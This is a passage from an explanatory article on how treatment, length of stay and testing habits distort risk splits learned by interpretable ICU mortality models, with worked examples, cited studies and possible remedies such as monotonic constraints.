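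They then trained EBMs on four sets of hospital records. The oldest, from the same source as the 1990s project, covered pneumonia patients at 78 American hospitals between July 1987 and December 1988, with 46 variables from the first 48 hours. The other three were successive versions of MIMIC, with 24,509, 27,349 and 76,540 hospitalizations that included an ICU stay. They used 100 bootstrap rounds instead of the software's default of 10, which gave better confidence intervals around each curve.

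#### The two tests

The test for a jump compares two versions of a variable's risk curve. One is the curve as the EBM learned it, with its step. In the other, a straight line between the neighbouring points replaces the step. The test statistic is

log-likelihood of the stepped curve − log-likelihood of the smoothed curve

The likelihood is the probability that a curve gives to the deaths and survivals that actually happened, so a positive result favours the jump.

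The invented ICU shows roughly how much data this needs. Suppose 1,000 patients are just below a creatinine of 3.5 and 1,000 just above, with death rates of 19% and 16.5%, and the smoothed curve gives both groups about 17.75%. The statistic is then about 1.1, meaning the outcomes are about three times as probable under the stepped curve as under the smoothed one. That is weak evidence, even with 2,000 patients. With 100 patients on each side, the outcomes are only 1.1 times as probable under the stepped curve, which is almost no evidence. A program that tests every threshold of every variable will also find some jumps by chance.

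The test for a reversal checks whether the curve rises or falls between each pair of neighbouring points, then finds where the direction changes. It counts only peaks, because a valley usually marks the healthy range, with danger on both sides. In the pneumonia data, for example, the creatinine curve has a valley at 1 mg/dL, which is normal, and a peak at 3.5 mg/dL, which normal physiology does not explain.

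#### What they found

Four of the findings concern measurements that ICU staff use every day:

| Variable | Data | Shape of the risk curve | Matching change in treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systolic blood pressure | Pneumonia | Risk rises sharply below 80 mmHg | None shown |
| Sodium | All three MIMIC versions | Risk rises above 145 mEq/L but falls from 150; it is lower above 155 than at 145 | More water and electrolyte replacement |
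| Creatinine | MIMIC-IV | Risk is highest at 3 to 5 mg/dL, then falls sharply | Continuous dialysis becomes more common at 3 and again at 6 |
| Age | All three MIMIC versions | Risk jumps at 80 | None shown |

In the pneumonia data, after adjustment for the other variables, the odds of death were more than 30% lower for patients with a history of chest pain, 20% lower for those with asthma and 18% lower for those with chronic lung disease. These results do not independently confirm the 2015 findings, because the patients came from the same source.

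Some distortions faded over the years. In the oldest version of MIMIC, risk rose steeply between a blood urea nitrogen of 20 and 35 mg/dL and then stayed level up to 100. In later versions the steep rise was much smaller. Jumps in risk at ages 50, 55 and 60 also smoothed out. Lengerich and colleagues credit better treatment protocols, among other things, though the patients and the records may also have changed in other ways over the same period. The creatinine reversal, however, grew stronger between MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV.

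The sodium result is the most persuasive of the four. A high sodium level usually means the body is short of water, and 145 is the top of the healthy range. There is no obvious biological reason for patients above 155 to be safer than patients at 145, so something other than physiology probably explains the difference. Lengerich and colleagues suggest that doctors treat severe cases aggressively and undertreat mild ones. The pattern appears in all three versions of MIMIC, but they all come from one Boston hospital and so reflect its treatment practices.

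The blood pressure finding fits this mechanism less well. If doctors began an effective treatment when pressure fell below 80, observed risk should drop at that point, as it drops above 3.5 in the invented ICU, but it rises. The treatment could explain the rise if it harmed patients who were only just below 80, but a pressure below 80 could equally mark the onset of shock, when organs stop getting enough blood. We cannot tell which explanation is right from the curve without treatment records for these patients.

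For age, the direction does fit, because observed risk should jump at 80 if doctors treat people over 80 less aggressively. But patients' own wishes to limit treatment could produce the same jump. In the pneumonia data, Caruana and colleagues wondered whether retirement and a change of health insurance explained a jump at 67, and whether doctors treating patients over 85 differently explained another at 86. They also said that the jump at 86 might be an artefact of the model, because the error bars were larger from that age upwards.

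### Testing the creatinine explanation

Creatinine is the best test case because other researchers have studied the same patients and treatment. The treatment in the table is continuous renal replacement therapy, a slow, round-the-clock form of dialysis. Lengerich and colleagues infer that it has lowered the risk for patients with very high creatinine below that for patients with healthy kidneys. They think giving it to more patients with lower creatinine levels could save lives.

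Dialysis fits the curve only partly as an explanation. Continuous dialysis becomes much more common at a creatinine of 3, where the range of highest risk begins. If dialysis explained the fall in risk, the fall should start there and not at 5. Doctors also give more treatment to sicker patients almost everywhere, so treatment would rise with creatinine whether or not it worked.

A peak in observed risk also cannot show that doctors should treat more patients at that level. Suppose that in the invented ICU the treatment does nothing for patients with a creatinine of 3, whose risk is 19% with or without it, but still halves the risk at 4. The observed risks are again 19% and 16.5%, so the risk curve is identical to the original one. Treating everyone at 3 would now save nobody, whereas in the original version it would cut their deaths almost by half.

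#### Other things that bend a curve

Sparse data can create a false decline in risk at the extremes. Caruana and colleagues, for example, saw risk appear to drop above the age of 100 and attributed this to having very few such patients. Lengerich and colleagues acknowledge the problem but reply that their bootstrap intervals widen where data are scarce, so readers can see which details to distrust. This is a reasonable answer to the objection about sparse data, though Caruana and colleagues warn that this kind of resampling tends to understate uncertainty in complex models. It does not address the remaining explanations, because their effects would reappear in every resample.

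Case mix may well explain a split on creatinine. People on long-term dialysis have persistently high creatinine, but they often come to the ICU for another reason. Chan and Ostermann (2013), in *Outcomes of Chronic Hemodialysis Patients in the Intensive Care Unit*, review a comparison of 797 such patients with 1,847 who needed dialysis for sudden kidney failure. In the ICU, 20.8% of the long-term patients died, against 54.1% of the others. Most studies in the review also found lower death rates among long-term dialysis patients, although two small ones found similar rates after matching patients for diagnosis and severity.

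A change in the mix of these two groups could greatly lower the overall risk of death without any change in treatment. Suppose long-term dialysis patients make up 10% of those with a creatinine of 4 and 60% of those with a creatinine of 8. With the death rates above, the overall risk would fall from 51% to 34%.

How long a patient survives can have a similar effect, because creatinine takes days to build up after the kidneys stop working. If it starts at 1 and rises by 1 a day, a patient who dies on day two never gets above 3, and only a patient who is still alive on day five can reach 6. In a model that uses the highest value of the whole stay, some of the earliest deaths will therefore appear at moderate levels. Using a fixed landmark time instead removes most of this problem.

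Severity that the records capture badly is another possibility. Creatinine comes from muscle, and extra fluid in the body dilutes it, so a low value can mean a frail or waterlogged patient. Chang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Association between predialysis creatinine and mortality in acute kidney injury patients*, provide a telling comparison. They studied 1,600 eICU patients who all received dialysis for sudden kidney failure, and left out people already on long-term dialysis:

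| | Creatinine below 4 mg/dL | Creatinine 4 mg/dL or more |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 857 | 743 |
| Died within 30 days | 44.9% | 21.9% |
| On a ventilator | 88.2% | 66.6% |
| On drugs to support blood pressure | 54.4% | 31.4% |
| Fluid overload | 30.1% | 13.7% |

Everyone in the table received dialysis, so receiving it cannot explain the high-creatinine group's lower mortality. The low-creatinine patients were much sicker in other ways. After adjustment for the recorded differences, their odds of death were still 77% higher, and the result was similar in 694 patients from MIMIC-III.

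This test is imperfect because the low-creatinine patients who received dialysis were probably unusually sick. Doctors usually need another reason, such as fluid overload, to start dialysis when creatinine is low. The comparison still shows that a reversed creatinine curve can arise with no difference in who gets dialysis.

Two other studies of continuous dialysis suggest that muscle is part of the reason. Among the 2,200 people in *The effects of muscle mass and quality on mortality of patients* (2023), those with more muscle were less likely to die. *Fluid balance-adjusted creatinine at initiation of continuous venovenous hemofiltration and mortality* (2018) found higher mortality among patients whose creatinine, corrected for extra fluid, was below 361 μmol/L (about 4.1 mg/dL) when they started treatment. The paper's explanation is that these patients had little muscle, began dialysis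 at an earlier stage of kidney failure, or both. If an earlier start does explain the higher mortality, that would weigh against extending dialysis to patients with lower creatinine.

#### What trials found

A randomized trial avoids all these problems, because chance decides who gets the treatment. In *Timing of Initiation of Renal-Replacement Therapy in Acute Kidney Injury* (2020), Bagshaw, Wald and colleagues randomly assigned ICU patients with severe kidney injury either to start dialysis within 12 hours or to wait until they clearly needed it. The average creatinine at the start was about 3.5, in the middle of the range where Lengerich and colleagues found the highest risk.

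| | Early dialysis | Standard care |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 1,465 | 1,462 |
| Received dialysis | 96.8% | 61.8% |
| Died within 90 days | 43.9% | 43.7% |
| Survivors still on dialysis at 90 days | 10.4% | 6.0% |

Far more patients received dialysis in the early-dialysis group than in the comparison group, but patients in the two groups were equally likely to die. The 95% confidence interval ranged from a 7% lower risk of death with early dialysis to a 9% higher risk. Early dialysis also caused more adverse events and left more survivors dependent on dialysis.

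The trial excluded patients who needed dialysis urgently, and doctors had to confirm that they were unsure whether to start it. Patients in the standard group could still have dialysis if they got worse, so the trial does not show that dialysis is useless. Dialysis may well save people with dangerous potassium levels and do little for others with the same creatinine.

*Accelerated versus standard initiation of renal replacement therapy for critically ill patients* (2021) combined ten trials with 4,753 patients and also found no overall effect on deaths, but it found lower mortality with early treatment in surgical ICUs and among patients who received continuous dialysis, the form in the MIMIC-IV curves. Magner, Clark and Hiremath (2021), in a letter to the journal, dispute both subgroup findings. They point out that the subgroups consisted of trials conducted only in surgical ICUs or using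 only continuous dialysis. The continuous-dialysis subgroup would therefore exclude patients who received that treatment in a trial that allowed several types.

Overall, the evidence is against reading the creatinine curve as a reason for more dialysis at lower levels. Treatment may still contribute to the curve's decline at very high levels, alongside case mix and muscle mass. Lengerich and colleagues write that their model of treatment decisions is simplified, that ICU data may not represent other settings, and that only prospective studies can establish cause. Their method is best at finding where a curve needs an explanation, but it doesn't show which explanation is correct.

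### Forecasting under current care and deciding whom to treat

A reversed split can still be the right one to use. Caruana gives the example of an insurer deciding how much money to set aside. Asthmatics with pneumonia die less often under current care, so a model that includes this pattern will make better financial forecasts. An ICU that wants to predict next month's deaths, or compare its results with another unit's, should likewise use the observed 16.5% death rate for patients with a creatinine of 4.

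Such a forecast is accurate only while care stays the same. If the hypothetical ICU lowered its treatment threshold from 3.5 to 3 and treated 90% of the patients at that level, their risk would fall to 11%. The model would keep predicting 19% until someone retrained it.

Deciding whom to treat requires a different quantity, which is how much the treatment would change a patient's risk. Suppose the invented ICU has 1,000 patients at each creatinine level and can treat 1,000 people in total, as it does now:

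| Policy | Treated at 3 | Treated at 4 | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current care | 100 | 900 | 355 |
| Treat the group with the higher observed risk | 1,000 | 0 | 400 |
| Treat the group with the higher untreated risk | 0 | 1,000 | 350 |

If a hospital used the tree to set priorities, 45 more patients would die with the same number of treatments. Its doctors' current decisions, which produced the misleading curve, already come within five deaths of the best result possible with 1,000 treatments. A reversal in the data is therefore not evidence that the doctors have been choosing badly.

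Many everyday uses of these rules are treatment decisions, even if nobody calls them that. Moving a patient out of the ICU ends intensive care. Checking a "low-risk" patient every four hours instead of every hour removes some of the attention that may have kept the risk low.

#### Why adding the treatment as a variable is not enough

Including the treatment in the model and reading off the risk for "not treated" solves this problem in the invented ICU, because doctors there decide whom to treat by creatinine alone. It can fail in a real ICU, where the untreated patients with a creatinine of 4 might be those who were already recovering, or those so close to death that doctors had stopped treatment. Their death rate could be 5% or 80%, and neither would be a typical patient's risk without treatment.

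*The risks of risk assessment* (2024) sets out three conditions for reading the number causally. The other variables must account for every difference between treated and untreated patients that also affects the outcome. The selection of patients must not have created a false association, as it might if hospitals admit only the mildest cases of one disease and the worst cases of another. And none of the other variables may be a result of the treatment, which rules out a creatinine measured after dialysis has begun. Developers usually choose variables to improve accuracy, so their models will seldom meet all three conditions.

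*Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (2019) supports the same conclusion with an experiment in which people's true risks without treatment were known. An ordinary prediction model severely underestimated the risk treated people would have faced without treatment, and including treatment as a variable did not properly correct this.

In a 2024 interview with the North Carolina Medical Journal, Caruana described a hospital that gives a daily baby aspirin to every patient with certain heart conditions. If the staff never miss a dose, the data contain no untreated patients, so no model trained on those data can learn what would happen to such patients without aspirin.

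### Warning signs and how to check them

Clinicians and analysts need to do most of these checks together, because clinicians know how the unit works and analysts can query the records.

| Warning sign | How to check |
|---|---|
| A worse measurement has a lower risk | Plot the share of patients who received each relevant treatment against the same measurement. See whether treatment rises where risk starts to fall, then repeat the risk curve among patients who all had the treatment. |
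| The cut is at a round number or a guideline value | Find out what staff do at that value. Count the readings on either side, since people also round numbers when they write them down. |
| A dangerous illness appears to protect patients | Ask clinicians how these patients reach the unit. Compare how ill they were on arrival and how soon treatment began. |
| Few patients lie beyond the cut | Print the number of patients and deaths on each side, with confidence intervals from bootstrap samples, and look for the same pattern in another hospital. |
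| One side may contain a different kind of patient | Compare diagnoses and long-term conditions across the cut. For creatinine, refit the model without people on long-term dialysis. |
| A measurement takes days to become extreme | Use only values from before a fixed landmark time and see whether the split survives. |
| One value is far more common than its neighbours | Check whether it stands for "not measured" or "assumed normal". In the pneumonia data, 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of 0 for this reason. |
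| Almost everyone beyond the cut received treatment | Count the untreated patients. If there are hardly any, look for a trial or for a hospital with a different policy. |

A change in practice is a particularly informative check. If a hospital moves its treatment threshold from 3.5 to 3 and the drop in risk moves with it, treatment is the likely cause. If the drop stays at 3.5, the analyst should look more closely at who those patients are.

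## When a split reflects length of stay or how often patients are measured

Some splits divide patients by how long they stayed in the ICU or how often staff drew their blood. These variables can predict death or readmission well enough for an algorithm to select them, but they do not measure anything in the patient's body, and some are not yet known when a clinician needs the prediction.

### Three meanings of length of stay

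"Length of stay" can mean three different times:

| Time | When staff know it | What a split on it can mean |
|---|---|---|
| Time before ICU admission | At ICU admission | The patient got worse on a ward, waited for a bed or had planned surgery |
| Time elapsed at prediction | At the landmark time | The patient has survived this long but has not yet left |
| Total stay | Only after discharge or death | When the stay ended, which depends partly on whether the patient died |

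These times are easy to confuse in the eICU database because it stores them as offsets, in minutes from ICU admission. Hospital admission usually has a negative offset, which gives the time before the ICU. A blood result with an offset of 600 came ten hours into the stay, and the ICU discharge offset is the total length of the ICU stay. If an analyst joins the raw tables and grows a tree, it may split on any of these offsets, or even on the patient's stay ID. A split such as "diagnosis offset at least 2,880" only means that somebody entered a diagnosis two days or more after ICU admission, although it looks clinical.

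Time in hospital before ICU admission is a legitimate predictor, and a Philips white paper (2021) lists it among the inputs to the company's own mortality model. A split on it can be hard to interpret, though, because treatment on a ward may improve a patient's readings before the ICU takes its first ones. *The effect of lead time bias on severity of illness scoring* (Tunnell, Millar and Smith, 1998), a pilot study of 76 patients, found that including data from before ICU admission raised APACHE II scores by up to 14 points. Two patients with identical readings at ICU admission may therefore have differed greatly in how ill they were a few hours earlier.

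### Total stay and the two-day landmark

Suppose 100 patients enter an ICU. Within two days, 20 die and 30 leave alive. Of the 50 who remain, 8 die later.

| Total stay | Patients | Deaths | Mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under two days | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| Two days or more | 50 | 8 | 16% |

A tree-growing algorithm would tend to choose this split because it lowers Gini impurity from 0.403 to 0.374. The split alone has an AUROC of 0.65. But clinicians can't apply it at admission, because they don't yet know which patients will stay at least two days. At a two-day landmark, all the remaining patients have stayed that long, so the split no longer separates them, leaving only their overall risk of 16%.

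The direction of the split is also arbitrary, because the short-stay group includes both the sickest patients and the healthiest. If 5 patients had died within two days and 45 had left alive, mortality in that group would be 10%, and short stays would look safer than long ones. Neither result would justify keeping patients longer or discharging them sooner.

Time elapsed at prediction doesn't have this problem. A model that predicts once at admission and again after two days can use it, and would correctly learn a risk of 28% at admission and 16% at two days. The risk falls because the group has changed and no longer includes patients who died early or recovered quickly. The fall does not mean that two days of intensive care made anyone safer.

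A landmark also limits which patients a rule applies to. Karim and colleagues' 24-hour landmark removed 13,685 of 65,283 patients, including people who died within hours, so a threshold from their model does not apply to about a fifth of the original group.

Developers might try replacing total stay in a split with a forecast of it, but that forecast can be poor. In *Machine Learning Prediction of ICU Mortality and Length of Stay*, Nguyen and Mittal (2026) trained models on first-day data from 20,058 MIMIC-IV patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, and tested them on MIMIC-III patients. The best model had an R-squared of 0.038 and was off by 89 hours on average, even though both databases come from the same hospital and cover overlapping years, which should have made the test easier. The ten extracted rules for length of stay did better, but they relied partly on billing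 codes assigned after discharge.

### Time hidden in other variables

Deleting length of stay from the predictors doesn't remove its influence. A maximum over the whole stay tends to rise with the number of measurements, because each new reading is another chance to exceed the earlier ones. Suppose each reading from a stable patient has an independent 5% chance of crossing some threshold. The chance that at least one crosses it is 40% with ten readings and 79% with thirty. Real readings from the same patient resemble each other, so the chance rises more slowly than this.

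In *Sampling rate causes bias in APACHE II and SAPS II scores*, Suistomaa, Kari and Ruokonen (2000) scored 69 emergency ICU patients twice for the same day. They first used the usual hourly charts and the blood tests that doctors had ordered, then monitor values taken every two minutes and blood tests every two hours. The denser data raised both scores by about 14%, and the risk of death predicted by SAPS II rose from 23% to 31%, although the patients were no sicker. *The use of intensive care information systems alters outcome prediction* (1998) describes a similar effect in 50 patients. Switching from handwritten to automatic charts raised predicted mortality by 15% with APACHE II and 25% with SAPS II.

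Leiden's urea-and-breathing rule uses the highest urea of the whole stay. Yang and colleagues report that patients who met the rule had a median ICU stay of 9.6 days, compared with 1.1 days for all patients. Urea has far more chances to cross the rule's threshold of 12.1 in nine days than in one, so the rule may partly select patients who stayed a long time.

That reading is an inference, and some evidence suggests it is not the full explanation. Long stays also reflect serious illness. Three-quarters of the group had a peak urea of at least 16.2, so most had not just barely crossed the threshold. The breathing condition covers only the last day, however long the stay. Length of stay is also among the study's variables, so the search could probably have used it directly, but it selected urea and breathing instead. The group's high peak C-reactive protein (a median of 252, against 94 overall)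 is weaker evidence of illness, because it is also a maximum over the whole stay.

The Leiden model can legitimately use the length of the ICU stay because it predicts at ICU discharge. But a doctor may read the rule as a warning about the kidneys when it partly reflects the patient's nine days in intensive care. The Leiden team could check this by comparing readmissions between patients with high and low peak urea among those who stayed about a week.

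A "last value" can hide time too, as the Wuhan tree did by using samples taken shortly before death or discharge.

### The Leiden count rules

A measurement count is the number of times staff recorded a test or vital sign. Two of the five Leiden rules include one:

| Rule | Patients | Readmitted |
|---|---|---|
| At least 6 potassium measurements in the first 24 hours, and not admitted after heart or chest surgery | 1,979 | 13.1% |
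| At least 2 platelet measurements in the first 24 hours, last urea below 9.2, and admitted after heart or chest surgery | 3,922 | 1.9% |

No patient can satisfy both, so together they cover 5,901 of the 9,737 training patients, or 61%. The predicted risk for most patients therefore depends partly on how often staff ordered a test.

The count in the potassium rule largely tracks how often staff checked blood gases, because blood gas machines, which measure oxygen and acidity, usually report potassium as well. The rule therefore probably has little to do with potassium itself. Yang and colleagues interpret it this way and suggest that frequent checks reflect an unstable patient or concern about electrolytes. This is plausible, because 74% of the group were emergency admissions, compared with 38% of all patients.

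The condition "Potassium (count/first24h) ≥ 6.0" means that potassium was measured at least six times in the first 24 hours. A potassium *level* of 6.0 mmol/L is dangerously high, so a doctor who overlooks the word "count" may think the rule identifies patients with high potassium.

The article describes its platelet rule inconsistently. The rule table requires two or more measurements, and the note beside it attributes the low risk to frequent routine monitoring of stable patients, but the results text describes the same group as having a "low number" of measurements. Under the rule as printed in the table, a heart surgery patient with only one platelet test does not qualify for the 1.9% risk. If no other rule applies, the model gives that patient a risk of 5.9%, about three times as high. The people who built the model reversed one of its five rules, so clinicians could make the same mistake.

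Two platelet tests may be the routine number after heart surgery. The count may also reflect length of stay. A quarter of the Leiden patients stayed 0.9 days or less, so their "first 24 hours" covered less than a full day. A patient who leaves after 14 hours has less opportunity for a second test.

The type of surgery explains the risks of these two groups better than the counts do. Judging by the article's table of patient characteristics, about 4.0% of heart and chest surgery patients were readmitted, compared with 10.6% of other patients. Adding the potassium condition raises the 10.6% to 13.1%. Adding the platelet and urea conditions lowers the 4.0% to 1.9%, and the article does not separate their effects. A clinician who sees "two platelet tests: 1.9%" could easily attribute the low risk to the tests, when it comes mostly from the kind of patient.

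#### The same count in another hospital

A threshold on a count also depends on how often the unit tests its patients. Yawata, Uchino and colleagues (2026), in *Association between ICU-level variation in arterial blood gas utilization and in-hospital mortality*, compared 117,546 patients in 87 Japanese ICUs. The average number of blood gas tests per patient on the first day ranged from about two to nearly six across units. The registry stores no more than six per patient, so the true range is probably wider. If potassium is measured about as often as blood gases, "at least six" would cover most patients in some of these units and hardly any in others.

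After Yawata and colleagues adjusted for how ill the patients were, the odds of death were 13% lower in the third of units that tested most than in the third that tested least, though the confidence interval included no difference. In Leiden, more testing was associated with a higher risk. Both results make sense if doctors within a unit test their sicker patients more, while differences between units come largely from local custom. A model trained in one hospital cannot separate these two reasons for testing.

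Testing frequency can also change within a single hospital. Yawata and colleagues cite an education programme that cut blood gas testing by 41.5% without increasing mortality. After a cut of that size, a patient who would have had eight tests would have about five and would drop out of Leiden's 13.1% group, even though their condition had not improved.

Baseline testing rates also vary across countries. *Continuous imputation of blood gas and metabolic panel laboratory values* (2026) reports a median of three measurements of a given blood test per ICU stay in MIMIC-IV. In Leiden, roughly 45% of the patients who had not had heart or chest surgery had at least six potassium measurements in the first day.

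### When the timing of a test predicts more than its result

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied how well the timing of doctors' test orders predicts whether patients will be alive about three years later. They used records from 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For each type of laboratory test, they compared a model that used the result with one that used the hour, the weekday and the time since the patient's previous test. Timing predicted survival better than the result did for 118 of the 174 tests where either kind of information helped.

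Among patients with a normal white blood cell count from a 4 am test, 85.4% survived. Among those tested at 4 pm, 91.4% of patients with an abnormally high count survived, as did 93.0% of those with an abnormally low one. Doctors seldom order this test in the middle of the night unless they are worried, so the time of the test was a stronger sign of risk than the result.

The finding does not transfer directly to intensive care. Agniel and colleagues included outpatients, so a 4 am test partly identifies people who were in hospital. Adjusting for the setting explained only part of the pattern. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* (2024) explains that inpatient units commonly draw blood in the early morning so that results are ready for the doctors' rounds. A 4 am test can therefore be routine in the ICU even if it suggests concern about a patient when data from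 the whole hospital are pooled. The same review describes a daily rhythm in ICU patients' glucose that researchers first attributed to the body clock, but that came partly from more frequent sampling of sicker patients.

For ICU patients, the results themselves seem to matter more. Shi, Hubbard and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit bias in ICU electronic health record data*, used MIMIC-III to predict death in the ICU within the next 12 hours:

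| Information used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Measurement counts and gaps only | 0.76 |
| Patient characteristics and measured values only | 0.85 |
| Both | 0.86 |

The number of measurements and the gaps between them predicted death fairly well by themselves, but they barely improved a model that already had the measured values. A developer who leaves them out may therefore lose very little accuracy and avoid rules that are hard to interpret. The study covered only patients with an arterial line at one hospital, so this result needs checking in other hospitals and patient groups.

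Shi and colleagues also found that measurement counts differed between groups of patients after adjustment for severity of illness. In the first 24 hours, staff recorded an average of 11.7 temperatures for White patients and 9.7 for Black patients. A rule that treated "at least 11 temperature readings" as a sign of danger would tend to miss more Black patients than equally ill White patients. The adjustment may have missed some differences in illness, but a developer would still need to check for this problem before using a count.

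### Coma scores in sedated patients

Recording habits can change the recorded value as well as the number of measurements. Staff score the Glasgow Coma Scale from 3 (completely unresponsive) to 15 (fully responsive), based on the patient's eye, speech and movement responses. A heavily sedated patient can't give those responses, whatever the state of their brain.

According to *Monitoring fairness in machine learning models that predict patient mortality* (van Schaik, Liu and colleagues, 2021), when staff cannot give a sedated patient a coma score because of medication, they should record that. Some enter 3 instead, and others enter 15. At the hospital in *SOFA in sepsis* (2024), nurses made a best guess based on clinical experience. A split at "coma score below 9" could therefore put the same sedated patient in the high-risk group in one ICU and the low-risk group in another.

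Philips describes a health system that deliberately changed how it recorded scores. From one year to the next, the share of patients with a score of 3 fell from 23.7% to 5.1%, and the hospital mortality predicted by APACHE IVa, a later version of the APACHE score, fell from 19.8% to 15.4%. The mortality predicted by Philips' own model, which has a separate category for patients whom staff cannot score, fell only from 11.0% to 10.4%. Philips has a commercial interest in that comparison, and the patients may have changed a little too, but the new way of recording scores is a much more likely explanation for the APACHE result than a sudden improvement in patients' health. At another health system, an update to the records software accidentally caused a smaller change of the same kind.

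Van Schaik and colleagues, who worked at Microsoft and Philips, compared ICUs by how often they recorded a Glasgow Coma Scale score of 3. With the alarm set at a predicted risk of 5%, an older model wrongly flagged 36% of survivors in the units that recorded 3s most often and 15% in the units that recorded them least often. The newer Philips model reduced these figures to 18% and 10%. Some of the remaining gap may reflect real differences between patients, since units that record many 3s may also have more patients in a coma.

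A low score can also mainly reflect treatment. *Early sedation and clinical outcomes of mechanically ventilated patients* (2014) studied patients who were already sedated when staff scored them, and interpreted the scores mostly as a sign of sedation depth. A split on such a score raises the same questions as any other split that reflects treatment.

### Using these signals for forecasts

Agniel and colleagues object to treating the effects of hospital routine as noise. They argue that a test ordered at 4 am reflects a doctor's experience, intuition and examination of the patient, which often appear nowhere else in the record. There is also good evidence that sicker patients have more data. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, studied 10,000 patients who had anaesthesia and found that those in a class for severe disease had about five times as many days with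 laboratory results as those in the healthiest class.

As with splits that reflect treatment, a hospital can therefore reasonably use the potassium rule to forecast readmissions as long as its staff keep ordering tests in the same way. Agniel and colleagues accept that such a model might work only in the hospital that built it and would need updating as practice changes.

The argument is weaker at the bedside. A doctor who ordered six blood gases was already worried about the patient, and the rule only converts that worry into a percentage. The percentage may still help a colleague who takes over at night and has not met the patient. But if a high predicted risk prompts staff to measure more often, a model that keeps updating its measurement counts will raise the predicted risk again, even if every new result is normal.

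Counts and maxima are also a poor basis for comparing hospitals. When Suistomaa and colleagues measured their patients more often, expected deaths rose while actual deaths stayed at eight. The ratio of actual to expected deaths under APACHE II fell from 0.60 to 0.50, so the ICU appeared to perform better only because it collected more data.

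## What to do with a misleading split

A split that reflects treatment, length of stay or testing habits may still be the right one for some decisions. In the invented ICU, the creatinine split is reversed because treatment makes the sicker patients look safer. A manager can use that split to plan beds, but it would mislead a doctor deciding who can go without the treatment.

The team should therefore settle what the rule is for, then choose the smallest change that makes it safe for that purpose. Six options, in rough order of how much they change, would give these risks in the invented ICU:

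| Option | Creatinine 3 | Creatinine 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the split and label it | 19% | 16.5% |
| Remove creatinine | 17.75% | 17.75% |
| Force risk to rise with creatinine | 17.75% | 17.75% |
| Flatten the curve by hand | 19% | 19% |
| Rebuild at a landmark time | 19% | 16.5% |
| Estimate the risk without treatment | 20% | 30% |

The figures assume equal numbers of patients at each creatinine level and no other variable that could stand in for creatinine. Removing, forcing and flattening all eliminate the reversal, but they leave patients with a creatinine of 4 with a predicted risk far below the 30% they would face without treatment.

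### Labelling the split or removing the variable

A label for the creatinine rule might read: "This rule predicts risk under current care. Nine in ten patients at or above 3.5 received the treatment. Do not use this rule to decide who needs the treatment." Adding the label does not reduce the model's accuracy, but the warning is lost as soon as somebody copies the threshold onto a handover sheet without it. A label is enough if a bed manager is using the rule, but a rule shown on a bedside screen needs a stronger safeguard.

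Removing the variable sounds safer, but other variables can carry the same signal. Suppose that 5 of 100 pneumonia patients with asthma died, compared with 90 of 900 without it. Eighty of the asthmatics use an inhaler, as do 20 of the others, and inhaler use itself makes no difference to risk. If the developer drops asthma and retrains, the model can split on inhalers instead:

| Group | Patients | Deaths | Risk |
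|---|---|---|---|
| Inhaler | 100 | 6 | 6% |
| No inhaler | 900 | 89 | 9.9% |

Most asthmatics still get a misleadingly low risk, and the reason is now harder to spot.

Removing a variable is the right choice when it would not be available at the time of prediction, or when it results from the outcome. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) trained ten models to identify survey respondents who had had a heart attack. Two of the variables, a diagnosis of angina or coronary disease and a chest scan, often follow a heart attack. Without them, the AUROC of every model fell from about 0.89 to about 0.84. The lower figure is the better estimate of how well the models would screen people.

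### Forcing risk to rise with the measurement

A monotonic constraint requires that predicted risk never fall as a chosen measurement rises, other things being equal. A developer can require the opposite for a measurement where low values are dangerous. The algorithm still tries every cut, but rejects any that puts the higher risk on the wrong side. A cut at a creatinine of 3.5 gives a predicted risk of 19% below it and 16.5% above, so a rising constraint rules it out however well it fits the data. If no other cut passes, the algorithm makes no split and every patient gets a predicted risk of 17.75%. XGBoost's *Monotonic Constraints* guide warns that constraints can leave trees unnecessarily shallow, and suggests letting the software consider more cut-points.

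Checking each split separately is not enough. Suppose a tree first splits at a creatinine of 2, with a risk of 8% below and 16% above, which the constraint allows. It then splits the low-creatinine patients by age, and 20% of those over 70 died. The tree would assign a 75-year-old a risk of 20% at a creatinine of 1.5 but only 16% at 2.5.

To prevent this, the software sets limits on all later groups. Auguste, Smirnov and Malory (2020), in *A better method to enforce monotonic constraints in regression and classification trees*, explain that LightGBM used the midpoint of the two sides, here 12%, as a ceiling for the low side and a floor for the high side. The older patients would get 12%, although 20% of them died. (In a boosted model, the limits apply to each tree's corrections, not to risks.) Auguste and colleagues proposed using the other side's own value, 16%, as the ceiling. They also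 proposed a slower method that keeps different limits for different kinds of patient. On census data about income, their best version reduced the model's error by only about 0.1% by the end of training, so the choice of method may matter little in a large boosted model.

#### How correlated variables get around a constraint

In the public discussion thread *Monotone models*, Garve asked for monotone constraints in the EBM software, and Rich Caruana replied that they often fail to do what people expect. If a dataset contains two copies of a variable and the developer constrains only one, the model can use the other to undo the constraint. In an ICU, creatinine and urea both rise when the kidneys fail, so constraining only creatinine may produce a reassuring creatinine curve but shift the reversal to the urea curve. Caruana added that this happens with every learning method but is easier to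 see in an EBM.

InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor* documentation recommends training the EBM without forcing the curve to run in one direction, then correcting the curve with isotonic regression. This method replaces neighbouring values that are in the wrong order with their weighted average, and repeats until none remain. It changes only that curve, so a heat map that combines creatinine with another variable could still contain values in the wrong order. The developers make an exception to this advice for relationships that are certain to run in one direction, as in some physical systems.

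#### When risk really does fall

A constraint can also stop a model from learning a real pattern. A patient who breathes six times a minute after an opioid overdose is in danger, but if predicted risk can only rise with respiratory rate, the model can't treat that rate as riskier than a normal one. Temperature, sodium and white cell count can also be dangerous when too low or too high.

A developer can first look at the unconstrained curve, using Lengerich and colleagues' distinction between valleys and suspicious peaks, and then constrain only the part where clinicians have good reason to expect rising risk.

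### Editing one curve by hand

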